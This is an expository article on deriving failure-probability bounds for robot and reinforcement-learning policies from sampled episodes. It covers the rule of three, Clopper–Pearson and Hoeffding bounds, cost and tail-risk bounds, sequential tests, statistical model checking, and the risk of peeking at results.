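# Safety guarantees from sampled episodes: statistical model checking, the scenario approach and their limits

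## What a bound from sampled episodes says

Engineers who want to know how often an automated system fails can run it many times and count the failures. From the count, they can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate and how often limits calculated this way are wrong. Medical researchers do the same when no one in a drug trial has a particular side effect. The true rate may not be zero, but the trial is evidence against a high one. The method is particularly attractive for robots, vehicle controllers and other systems that act step by step, because it does not require equations for the world in which the system acts.

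The system under test is an *agent*, which repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, for choosing each action from what it observes. The *environment* is everything that responds to those actions. For a warehouse robot, that means the floor, the shelves, the people and the friction under the wheels. An *episode*, or rollout, is one complete run from a starting condition to a fixed end, and T is its length in steps. Before the test, someone writes down a property that every episode should have, such as "no collision within 1,000 steps". A *failure* is an episode that violates the property.

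Episodes vary by chance because the starting condition varies, the environment does not always respond in the same way, and some policies choose partly at random. Together these determine a distribution over possible episodes, and the *failure probability* p is the chance that an episode from that distribution is a failure. In principle, one could calculate p from a *dynamics model*, an explicit description of how the next state depends on the present state and action, but nobody has a model that permits this for a legged robot on loose ground.

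### From a whole episode to one yes or no

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, get around this by keeping only one number from each episode. In one of their test cases, a simulated robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom handles an egg of uncertain mass and friction. Each run produces a long record of joint positions and contacts, but they keep only J, which is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. However complicated the hand is, J behaves like the toss of a biased coin that comes up 1 with unknown probability p, so a tester only needs to be able to run the simulator.

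The bound therefore depends only on the number of episodes N, the number of failures k and the error rate that the tester accepts. For the same k and error rate, a robotic hand with 20 joints needs no more episodes than a thermostat to reach the same bound. The episodes can also come from a physical robot that repeats the task, instead of a simulator.

The idea predates its use on neural policies. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes it for random systems in general. Each simulation supplies one variable with the value 0 or 1, and the system only has to be executable. The paper also requires that a finite run settle whether the property holds. This allows "no collision within 1,000 steps" but excludes "no collision ever", because no run is long enough to confirm it.

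Reducing each episode to a success or failure loses information about severity. A near miss counts as a success, and a scratched bumper counts the same as a death unless the tester defines separate failures for them.

Testers accept that drawback because they can count failed episodes without seeing inside the policy. In a current example, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer, such as a telecom operator, whose vendor supplies a control policy only as a sealed program or a remote service. The buyer can send observations and receive actions but cannot inspect the policy.

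### Reading the result

Suppose a tester runs 3,000 independent episodes and sees no failures. The standard calculation then gives an upper bound ε of about 0.001 on the policy's failure probability, with 95% confidence. This is because a policy with a failure probability above 0.001 would complete 3,000 episodes without a failure less than 5% of the time.

In that result, 0.001 (one failure in a thousand episodes) is an upper bound on the policy's failure rate p. The 95% describes how reliably the procedure gives a correct bound. If many testers each ran a fresh set of 3,000 episodes and computed a bound by the same rule, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true p.

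The 95% describes the method before the data arrive, not the probability that p is below 0.001. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this misreading the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and refute it with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating an average. The procedure takes two measurements and reports an interval containing all numbers if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. Before the measurements, it has a 50% chance of reporting an interval that contains the true average. Afterwards, anyone can see whether the interval contains it, so the 50% no longer applies. The problem is less visible with the sensible bound for 3,000 episodes, but its 95% is the same kind of probability.

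A probability for p itself also requires a prior distribution, which states how likely each value of p was before the test (*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). If the tester's prior treats all values of p as equally likely, 3,000 clean episodes do give a 95% probability that p is below about 0.001. A tester who had reason to expect a worse policy would get a higher bound from the same episodes. The misreading is common among people who know statistics. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statistics teachers, and found the misreading in all groups.

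The bound also differs from the observed failure rate. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) compares 10 safe landings out of 10 with 200 out of 200. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 26% in the first case and 1.5% in the second. The gap between the observed rate and the bound can decide whether a policy goes into use. One policy that GS and colleagues tested, a controller for a simulated car, failed in 460 of 10,000 episodes, or 4.6%. Their limit for acceptance was a failure probability of 5%, but the upper bound was 5.1%, so they rejected the policy. The limit is a decision about risk, and a buyer can lower it without changing the confidence level.

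A ceiling of 0.001 also bounds only the average failure probability over episodes. Every episode may carry the same small risk, or one starting condition in a thousand may lead to certain failure while all the others are safe. Counting failures does not distinguish these cases, so a system that meets the ceiling could still fail every time for a customer who always starts from the bad condition.

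### The four premises

Written out as an argument, the step from 3,000 clean episodes to a statement about the policy in use has four premises.

1. The test episodes are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): all come from the same distribution, and none influences another.
2. The test records failures correctly.
3. The tester fixed the policy before the test.
4. Episodes in deployment come from the same distribution as episodes in the test.

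The conclusion is that an episode in deployment fails with probability at most 0.001, at 95% confidence. The first three premises are enough to bound the failure probability on the *test distribution*. The fourth extends that bound to the *deployment distribution*. The 3,000 results are no evidence for the fourth premise, because they all come from the test. Vincent and colleagues assume that episodes are i.i.d. and that the simulator matches reality exactly, and they concede that these assumptions never hold exactly in practice.

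Keeping episodes independent takes some care even in simulation. GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a fresh random state before each episode and draw all the noise anew. Restarting a simulator 3,000 times from the same random seed would produce the same episode 3,000 times. The problem is subtler on hardware. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs without a break.

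Recording episodes correctly depends first on what the tester counts as a failure. An agent can avoid every safety violation by ending each episode immediately, so GS and colleagues count an episode as failed if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. In their results, one policy for a simulated walking robot missed its goal in only 1.5% of 10,000 episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8% of them, so a tester who counted only missed goals would have approved it.

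Scoring can also go wrong after the definition is settled. Many robot laboratories now let a trained model judge success from video, and *Physical AI* points out that such a judge cannot detect excessive force that leaves no visible trace, or help from a person outside the frame. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, 3,000 episodes without a recorded failure support an upper bound of 0.002 on the failure rate instead of 0.001. If it always misses one type of failure, the episodes support no upper bound on the rate of that type.

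The third premise rules out testing many versions of a policy and keeping the one with the best score, which is normal practice in machine learning. Some of that score is luck, and the best of many versions has usually had more luck than the rest. Vincent and colleagues show that a bound for the best of several versions needs a correction for the number of versions. The premise also rules out a policy that keeps learning after the test, because the policy in use is then no longer the one the tester sampled.

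### Claims of other kinds

Several other results in the literature also go by the name of safety guarantee, and they answer different questions.

One kind of certificate concerns a single decision. Suppose a car's policy brakes in response to a certain camera image. The certificate guarantees that the policy would still brake after any change to the image smaller than a stated amount, including the worst change an attacker could choose. No number of random episodes can guarantee this. But the certificate does not show that braking was right or where the car will be fifty steps later, so a policy that consistently makes the wrong choice can still pass.

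A proof from a dynamics model covers every trajectory in full. One common form uses a barrier function, a function of the state that is nonnegative only where the state is safe and that the controls can always keep from turning negative. The second requirement is the harder one to meet. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that is still inside its permitted area but already moving too fast to stop before the edge. A valid barrier excludes such states, and with them failures so rare that 3,000 episodes would probably miss them. But the proof is only as reliable as the model. The survey makes the same point about shielding, which blocks actions that a simplified model marks as dangerous, and adds that an accurate simplification is hard to get when a robot handles objects. A bound from a simulator has a similar weakness, since the simulator may be wrong too. A bound from physical trials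 avoids this problem, but the trials must still resemble use. As GS and colleagues argue, the buyer of a sealed policy can rarely choose between a proof and a sampled bound, because methods of proof usually need access that the vendor will not give.

A worst-case claim, that no disturbance within some allowed set makes the system fail, is stronger still. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes falsification, the search for any disturbance that causes a failure, from estimating the probability of failure. Finding one such disturbance refutes the worst-case claim, but it doesn't refute the bound of 0.001 if the disturbance is rare enough under the test distribution. Legay and Delahaye warn that simulation cannot verify systems in which some choices have no probabilities attached. If nobody can say how likely a disturbance is, there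 is no distribution to sample and therefore no p to bound.

### Why the sample has to be the whole episode

Recording only a single yes or no from an episode of 1,000 steps seems wasteful, because the episode contains 1,000 transitions from one state to the next. An alternative is to sample individual steps, which is quicker, and combine the results.

Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2023), in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, construct a case in which this fails badly. They divide the system's possible states into cells. Every run that starts in cell P0 moves next into the part of cell P4 that they colour blue. From the blue part, the system goes in one step to P6, which is unsafe. From the rest of P4, the white part, it goes to P7, which is safe. So every run from P0 ends in the unsafe cell.

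Suppose a tester samples single steps, with starting points spread evenly over each cell. All the samples from P0 go to P4, while those from P4 split between P6 and P7. If the blue part makes up a tenth of P4, the tester will multiply 1 by 0.1 and conclude that a run from P0 reaches the unsafe cell one time in ten. In fact, every run from P0 reaches it. More samples from P4 would only make the estimate of 0.1 more precise, but a tester who ran whole episodes from P0 would see a failure in the first one.

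The tester wrongly spread the starting points for the second step evenly over P4, but real runs enter P4 only at the blue part. In general, the tester chooses the distribution of a run's first state, and the system's behaviour determines the distribution of the later states. A guarantee from sampled steps therefore holds for one more step from a starting point drawn from the same distribution. Coppola and colleagues stress that it does not extend to the step after that without further assumptions. Sampling whole episodes avoids this problem because the later states arise as they would in use.

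Part of the problem returns if episodes stop too early. In another example from Coppola and colleagues, the state is a number between 0 and 1 that halves at every step until it is at or below a small threshold, then jumps back above one half. Suppose the jump counts as a failure, the threshold is 0.001, and the starting number is drawn uniformly from the whole range. A one-step episode fails only if it starts at or below the threshold, which has probability 0.001, but a twelve-step episode always fails. An upper bound of 0.001 on the failure probability would be correct for the one-step episodes but useless to anyone who runs the system for longer, so a bound has to state the episode length T it applies to.

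Longer episodes do not increase the number of trials, N. *Physical AI* notes in its advice on statistics that an episode of 1,000 steps still counts as one trial. In the running example, N is 3,000 even if the 3,000 episodes contain three million steps in total.

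## Computing the bound from a finite number of episodes

The bound of 0.001 for 3,000 clean episodes comes from one short equation. A policy with failure probability p gets through a single episode without failing with probability 1 − p, and through N independent episodes with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.01, the chance of 3,000 clean episodes is less than one in a trillion. If p is 0.0001, it is 74%. Somewhere between these values lies an ε at which a clean test has exactly the probability δ that the tester accepts as an error rate:

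(1 − ε)^N = δ, so ε = 1 − δ^(1/N)

For N = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.000998. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm.

When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is approximately −ε, so the formula simplifies to ε ≈ ln(1/δ)/N. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 2.996, so the bound is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now require it for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies it to software.

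Because of the logarithm, the bound grows slowly as the required confidence increases. With 3,000 episodes, the bound is 0.0015 at 99% confidence instead of 95%, and 0.0046 at 99.9999%.

Published bounds for the same data can differ because some are one-sided and others two-sided. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the formula above gives a success probability of at least 86.1%, while *Physical AI* reports 83.2%. The lower figure comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. A tester who only needs an upper limit on the failure probability can use the one-sided bound, which allows the full 5% in that direction.

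### When some episodes fail

Suppose that 3 of the 3,000 episodes fail. The observed failure rate is 0.001, but the true rate could easily be higher. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the largest p at which the probability of 3 or fewer failures is at least δ. At p = 0.00258, the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures in 3,000 episodes are about 0.04%, 0.33%, 1.3% and 3.3%. They add up to 5%, so the bound for δ = 0.05 is about 0.0026. With no failures, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)^N, and the bound is the same as in the previous calculation. For k failures in N episodes, the bound equals the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k, which statistical software can compute.

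Vincent and colleagues prove that the method errs in at most a fraction δ of tests, whatever the true p. It errs when the failure count is so low that the bound computed from it falls below p. For any given p, the counts that low have a total probability of less than δ by construction.

Each failure raises the bound and lengthens the test that a given bound requires:

| Failures k | Observed rate in 3,000 episodes | 95% upper bound | Episodes needed for a bound of 0.001 |
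|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | about 4,740 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | about 7,750 |
| 10 | 0.0033 | 0.0056 | about 16,960 |

The number of extra episodes needed per failure falls as failures accumulate. GS and colleagues calculate how many episodes a buyer needs to show a failure probability of at most 5% with 90% confidence. A test with no failures needs 45 episodes, a test with one failure needs 77, and a test with 50 failures needs 1,202. In the last case the observed failure rate is 4.2%, close to the 5% ceiling. The tester has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because adding more after a failure until the bound looks good enough requires the sequential methods of statistical model checking.

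No other bound computed from the failure count alone can improve on Clopper–Pearson, but one that also uses a random number can. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses such a bound for robots that learn from human demonstrations. The method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the success count. This removes the slack that comes from counts being whole numbers, so the bound holds in exactly 95% of tests instead of at least 95%.

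After 3,000 clean episodes, a random draw of 0.5 lowers the bound on the failure probability from 0.0010 to 0.0008, and any draw above 0.95 lowers it to zero. One in twenty tests with no failures would therefore lead to the conclusion that the policy never fails. The procedure is valid in the long run, but a manufacturer would have trouble defending it after an accident, so the slightly higher Clopper–Pearson bound is better for a safety claim.

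### Why an estimate costs more than a ceiling

A tester may want to know p itself to within ±0.001, instead of only showing that it is below 0.001. The usual tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its true mean. For the observed failure rate k/N and a margin h, it states:

P(|k/N − p| ≥ h) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nh²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for N gives N = ln(2/δ)/(2h²). For h = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.84 million episodes, more than 600 times as many as the clean test needs. Dividing the margin h by ten multiplies N by a hundred, to about 184 million, whereas the clean test needs only ten times as many episodes, about 30,000, for a ceiling ten times lower.

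The difference in growth comes from how much the counts vary. A policy with failure probability ε fails Nε times on average in N episodes, and the chance that it never fails is about e^(−Nε). This chance drops to 5% when Nε reaches 3, so if ε is the ceiling, a test with no failures needs about 3/ε episodes.

The observed rate scatters around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), so bringing the scatter down to the size of h requires N to grow in proportion to p(1 − p)/h². Hoeffding's inequality holds for every p, including 0.5, where the scatter is greatest, so its sample size grows as 1/h². If p is near 0.001, so is p(1 − p), and about 3,800 episodes would usually put the observed rate within 0.001 of p. Most of the 1.84 million episodes are needed only because the inequality must also hold for a policy that fails about half the time.

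Hoeffding's inequality is therefore wasteful for rare failures. For example, in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a slower controller for a simulated chemical reactor. An episode counted as a success if the network stayed within a set tolerance of the original controller at every step. Of 34,980 episodes, 99.87% succeeded. Hoeffding's margin at 99% confidence is 0.0087, so they concluded that at least 99% of episodes succeed.

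That result corresponds to about 45 failures, for which Clopper–Pearson gives an upper bound of about 0.002, instead of 0.01, at the same confidence. A test of about a thousand episodes would probably have been enough to support the paper's conclusion.

### When each episode has a cost

Vincent and colleagues also bound quantities that reflect severity. Here J is any number that measures how badly an episode went, such as the damage in euros. A tester can summarize J's distribution in several ways.

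The *expected cost* is the average cost over all episodes. The *value at risk* at level τ is the smallest cost that at least a fraction τ of episodes do not exceed. The *conditional value at risk* at level τ is the average cost over the fraction 1 − τ of episodes with the highest costs. Formally, it is the average of the value at risk over all levels from τ to 1, so at τ = 0 it equals the expected cost.

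Suppose a delivery robot causes €1 of wear in 98% of episodes and €100 of damage in the other 2%. The value at risk at level 0.95 is €1, because 95% of episodes cost no more than that. The expected cost is €2.98. The worst 5% of episodes consist of the 2% that cost €100 and another 3% that cost €1, so the conditional value at risk is €40.60. A buyer who looked only at the value at risk would not learn about the €100 accidents.

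To bound the value at risk, the tester sorts the N observed costs from lowest to highest and reports the kth lowest, written J(k). This bound is too low only if at least k episodes have costs below the true value at risk. Each episode has probability at most τ of doing so, so in the worst case the number that do follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability τ. The tester picks the smallest k for which the binomial probability of k or more is at most δ. With 100 episodes and τ = 0.7, the bound is the 75th lowest cost for δ = 0.2 and the 78th for δ = 0.05, while a plain estimate would use the 70th.

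In the running example, the rule gives 95% confidence that at most one episode in a thousand has a higher cost than any of the 3,000 observed. The tester does not have to set a failure threshold beforehand or know anything about the shape of the distribution.

An average is harder to bound because it depends on the whole distribution. Vincent and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which compares the observed share of episodes whose cost is at most a given value with the true share. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share exceeds the true share by at most g = √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) for all values simultaneously. For 100 episodes and δ = 0.2, g is about 0.09.

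The true distribution could therefore have 9% of its episodes at costs higher than any in the sample. To allow for this, the bound on the expected cost drops the cheapest 9% of the sample and puts the same share at the maximum possible cost, Jmax:

g·Jmax + (k/N − g)·J(k) + (J(k+1) + … + J(N))/N

Here k is the smallest position for which k/N is at least g, and the middle term only accounts for a fraction of an episode. The bound on the conditional value at risk makes the same replacement within the tail of worst episodes. For τ = 0.7, a plain estimate would average the 30 worst of 100 episodes. The bound instead averages roughly the 21 worst and nine imaginary episodes at the maximum.

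### Why averages need a known maximum

Both bounds are useless without a value for Jmax. Suppose one episode in a million causes damage of a trillion euros. Such accidents add a million euros to the expected cost, but a sample of 3,000 episodes would almost certainly not include one. Without a maximum cost, a rare and expensive enough accident could invalidate any bound on the mean computed from the sample. The bound on the value at risk needs no maximum, because such rare accidents barely affect the value at risk. If they happen once in a million episodes, they change the probability of exceeding any given cost by at most one in a million.

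Vincent and colleagues suggest truncating costs at a chosen limit when nobody can derive a maximum. The calculation is then valid for the truncated cost, but an accident above the limit is averaged in as if its cost equaled the limit. The choice of limit can therefore matter more to a safety claim than the number of episodes.

A generous maximum also increases the number of episodes needed for a tight bound. GS and colleagues ran a policy for 10,000 episodes on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal, with slight noise in its actions. The policy failed in 10.9% of episodes, and the upper bound on its failure probability was 11.6%. The average reward in the same episodes was 26, but Hoeffding's inequality guaranteed only that the true average was above −274. The margin was 300 because the permitted range was about 20,000 points per episode. For safety costs, the range was only about 1,000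 and the margin was 15. Reducing the reward margin from 300 to 3 would take 10,000 times as many episodes.

### Checking the bounds on simulated robots

Bounds can be mathematically correct but too loose to use, so Vincent and colleagues tested them on three simulated walking and swimming robots, Half Cheetah, Ant and Swimmer. They fixed a sequence of actions for each robot and ran it 10,000 times to approximate the true values closely. They then computed each bound 1,000 times, using 100 new episodes each time, with δ = 0.2 and τ = 0.7.

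All four types of bound were at or above the true value in at least 80% of repetitions, as the theory predicts. The bounds on the value at risk and the failure probability were tight and sometimes fell below the true value, which an error rate of up to 20% allows. The bounds on the expected cost and the conditional value at risk were somewhat loose, as expected with 100 episodes, nine of them moved to the maximum.

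The failure bound also served as an acceptance test for 20 randomly generated action sequences. An episode failed if the Ant's body left a given range of heights, and a sequence passed the test if the upper bound on its failure probability was at most 30%. Each test used ten episodes, so with δ = 0.2 a sequence could fail at most once and still pass. Over 1,000 repetitions of the test per sequence, sequences with a true failure probability above 30% passed less than 20% of the time.

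Short tests protect the buyer but can reject good policies. The ten-episode test would reject a policy that fails in 10% of episodes, well below the limit, about 26% of the time. Using more episodes reduces these rejections without weakening the buyer's protection.

These experiments checked the bounds under favourable conditions. The action sequences lasted 20 steps and did not react to events during the run, and all the randomness came from the starting position. Vincent and colleagues had to increase that randomness to test the failure bound, because the Ant never left the permitted range at the default setting. Most importantly, the small tests and the 10,000 reference runs came from the same simulator, so the results provide no evidence about a real robot.

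Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues repeated the exercise with neural policies that control simulated robot arms from camera images. For each of five tasks, they computed 100 bounds from 40 episodes each and compared them with 1,000 reference episodes. The bounds with nominal 95% confidence held in 90 to 97 of the 100 cases, depending on the task. They also tested a physical arm that pours ice from a cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which supports a success probability of at least 64%. Many robotics papers report fewer than 50 trials, but even 50 are far too few to establish a ceiling of 0.001.

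### Why complexity does not appear in the formulas

The failure bound does not depend on a robot's complexity because it uses only the number of failed episodes, and the cost bounds do not depend on it for a similar reason. The bound on the value at risk uses only the number of episodes whose cost lies below a certain level. This is a count of independent yes-or-no events, so its distribution is binomial and depends only on N and the probability of each event. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality uses the same kind of comparison at every cost level and holds for any distribution of costs.

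A method that has to examine the whole state space would need far more than 3,000 episodes. Dividing each of 20 joint angles into ten intervals produces 10^20 combinations, and 3,000 episodes would leave practically all of them unvisited. The sampled bound is still valid because it concerns how often episodes fail, wherever in the state space the failures occur. Complexity does affect the bound when the tester uses the same episodes to design or choose the policy, as in the scenario approach.

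### Bounds from bets and simulators

Physical trials cost far more than simulated ones, and much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to get more information from each trial. One approach replaces the fixed sample with a series of hypothetical bets. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses it to bound a robot's average performance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

For each candidate value of the average, a gambler starts with one euro and bets on the outcome of each trial at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. If it is correct, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 euros is at most 5%. The tester therefore rules out every candidate for which the wealth reaches 20 euros. Because the 5% limit applies to the whole sequence of trials, the bound is valid no matter when the tester stops.

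The zero-failure bound is a special case in which the gambler tests a candidate failure probability m by staking everything on each episode being clean. Each clean episode multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1/(1 − m), so after N clean episodes it exceeds 20 euros whenever (1 − m)^N is below 0.05. For N = 3,000, that again rules out every m above 0.000998. But after a single failure the gambler has no money left to bet, so the bound can never improve.

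A gambler who stakes half their money on each episode can keep betting after a failure, but the resulting bound is weaker. After 3,000 clean episodes the bound is about 0.0020 instead of 0.0010, and with three failures it is about 0.0034 instead of 0.0026. Practical methods adjust the stake as results come in.

Chen and Weng use simulators to choose the stakes. If the simulators predict the robot's results well, the gambler wins faster against wrong candidates and the interval shrinks sooner. Poor predictions leave the interval wider but still valid, because the guarantee holds for any stake chosen before the trial. Chen and Weng have so far demonstrated the method only on synthetic examples.

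Betting still requires a known maximum. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses betting to bound the safety cost of policies that move from a simulator to the real world, and its proof requires the method to first force every value into a known range.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use simulated results more directly. They run the policy in many simulated scenes, repeat a random selection of them on the physical robot, and correct the simulated average by the average difference between the paired results. If the policy succeeds in 90% of simulated scenes but does 10 percentage points worse on the robot in the paired trials, the corrected estimate is 80%. The confidence interval accounts for chance in both the simulated average and the correction. In their experiments with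 robot arms, the method needed 20–25% fewer physical trials to reach a similar interval, though they describe a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

Scores with more than two values can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of policies by how much of the task each one completes. A robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero, but partial credit separates them quickly. On data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated episodes, the paper's sequential test needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed sample size, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests that use only success or failure.

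These savings apply to estimates of average performance and differences between policies, but not to establishing a bound of 0.001 on the real failure rate. Even if 60 physical trials all agree perfectly with their simulated counterparts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the rate at which the robot and the simulator disagree. Some of those disagreements could be failures that the simulator never produces. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would again require about 3,000 physical trials.

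## Statistical model checking of a policy

In a fixed test, the tester decides in advance what counts as a failure and how many episodes to run. In statistical model checking, the tester writes the required property as a formula precise enough for a program, called a *monitor*, to check on each simulated episode. Instead of fixing the number of episodes, the tester can use a statistical rule to decide when there is enough evidence to stop and give a verdict.

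The formula uses a *temporal logic*, a notation for the order and timing of events. For a delivery robot it could be:

P≥0.999 [ ¬collision U≤1000 goal ]

Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The robot must, with probability at least 0.999, reach its goal within 1,000 steps without colliding on the way. The part in brackets is true or false of a single episode, and the part outside limits the failure probability p to at most 0.001.

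Writing the property as a formula reveals choices that are easy to miss in ordinary language. A robot that never moves violates the formula, even though it never collides. A robot that reaches the goal and then hits a wall satisfies it, so a tester who wants to rule out that case needs a different formula.

The monitor reads the states as the simulator produces them. It can end the episode at the first collision, on arrival at the goal or at step 1,000, because nothing later can change the verdict. Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, call the shortest initial part of a run that settles the verdict the minimal sufficient prefix. Monitors can also check recorded runs. *ROVER* (2025) applies temporal-logic rules to 100 recorded runs of a policy that drives in the video game Mario Kart. If all 100 runs satisfied a rule, the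 95% upper bound on its violation rate would be about 3%.

### Sampling instead of enumerating states

The older alternative, *probabilistic model checking*, calculates the probability of a property from a complete dynamics model. This avoids sampling error but has to cover every state the system can reach, which is impractical for a robot with many joints. The checker must also track how much of the property each run has fulfilled. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that this can make the model exponentially larger. All but three of the tools in its comparison check only single decisions of a policy.

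Younes and Simmons (2002), in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, avoided the enumeration by simulating runs and testing a hypothesis about them. Their method needs only a way to generate runs, and a simulation stores little more than the current state. But the verdict can be wrong, and the tester chooses the probability of error beforehand.

*Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) considers systems that nobody can restart at will, such as a large computer network already in use. The tester has only a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot collect more to reach a chosen error rate. The paper's method instead reports how strong the evidence is, and it can return "don't know". A later paper, *Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems*, recommends the approach of Younes and Simmons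 whenever testers can simulate on demand, because it gives them full control over the error rate.

### Wald's sequential test

Younes and Simmons took their stopping rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, who published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. The tester names a good failure probability and a bad one, for example 0.001 and 0.003. After each episode, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be under the bad value than under the good one. For k failures in n episodes, the ratio is:

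(0.003/0.001)^k × (0.997/0.999)^(n−k)

If the tester allows a 5% chance of error in each direction, the test ends in acceptance when the ratio falls to 1/19 (0.05/0.95) and in rejection when it rises to 19. Until then, the tester keeps running episodes.

Each clean episode multiplies the ratio by about 0.998, so the ratio reaches 1/19 after about 1,470 clean episodes in a row. Each failure triples the ratio, which takes about 548 more clean episodes to undo.

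| Failures so far | Accept after about | Reject if they occur within about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,470 episodes | – |
| 1 | 2,020 episodes | – |
| 2 | 2,570 episodes | – |
| 3 | 3,120 episodes | 178 episodes |
| 4 | 3,670 episodes | 727 episodes |
| 5 | 4,220 episodes | 1,276 episodes |

If p is 0.001, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 19 is at most 1 in 19, or about 5.3%, as with the gambler's wealth in the betting bounds. This limit is slightly above 5% because Wald's thresholds are approximations. With thresholds of 20 and 1/20, the limit is exactly 5%, and a test with no failures takes about 1,495 episodes.

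A fixed test with the same two error rates would need about 5,200 episodes and would accept a policy with up to nine failures. Wald's test needs about 3,000 on average if p is 0.001 and about 2,300 if p is 0.003. Very bad policies fail the test much sooner, which matters when each episode takes a minute on a physical robot.

Acceptance after 1,470 clean episodes is evidence against a failure probability of 0.003, but it does not establish that the probability is at most 0.001. A fixed-length test could rule out 0.003 with about 1,000 clean episodes, but it would reject a policy with a failure probability of 0.001 about 63% of the time, because a single failure is enough for rejection. The additional episodes in Wald's test reduce the chance of rejecting such a policy.

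The calculation assumes a monitor that never errs. Younes and Simmons also adapted the test to verdicts that are sometimes wrong, but the tester needs an upper bound on the monitor's error rate, because without one no number of episodes is enough. Suppose that a monitor misses up to 10% of failures but never raises a false alarm. If a policy fails in 0.3% of episodes, the monitor might report failures in only 0.27%, and a test with no reported failures would need about 1,730 episodes instead of 1,470.

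### The indifference region

When p is between 0.001 and 0.003, the test has no guaranteed error rate. Younes and Simmons call this range the *indifference region*, since the tester has declared either verdict acceptable there. A policy with p = 0.0018 has roughly even odds of passing. It also takes the most episodes to judge, more than 4,000 on average, because its results fit 0.001 and 0.003 about equally well.

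Some gap is needed to keep both error rates small, because no practical number of episodes can separate a policy with a 0.2% failure rate from one with a 0.2001% failure rate. Narrowing the gap lengthens the test. With 0.002 as the bad value, acceptance takes about 2,940 failure-free episodes instead of 1,470. A buyer with a firm limit should use that limit as the bad value, because policies with failure rates inside the gap can pass.

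Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020), in *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*, do not use an indifference region. They assume only that the true probability differs from the threshold, and they sample until the evidence places it above or below. The tester therefore doesn't have to choose a gap, but can't state a maximum test length in advance, because the true probability may be arbitrarily close to the threshold.

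### Why peeking breaks a fixed bound

Wald's test allows the tester to check the results after every episode and decide whether to continue, but the fixed-N bounds do not. Suppose a tester wants a bound of 0.001 and plans 2,995 episodes, but one fails. The tester breaks this rule by extending the test to 4,740 episodes, the number the Clopper–Pearson formula requires with one failure, then to about 6,300 after a second failure and about 7,750 after a third.

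Each of these numbers is correct for a test planned at that length. But a policy with a failure probability just above 0.001 can now pass at four points. It passes at the first with probability 5%, and the extensions add 2.6, 1.8 and 1.4 percentage points. The total error rate is 10.8%, more than twice what the tester would report.

The more often a tester checks the interval, the more likely it is to be wrong at one of the checks. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that if the checks continue forever, the usual intervals can be certain to exclude the true value at some point. Random fluctuations in the observed rate shrink as episodes accumulate, but the intervals shrink slightly faster than the largest of those fluctuations. A tester who stops at such a moment can therefore report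 a wrong interval every time.

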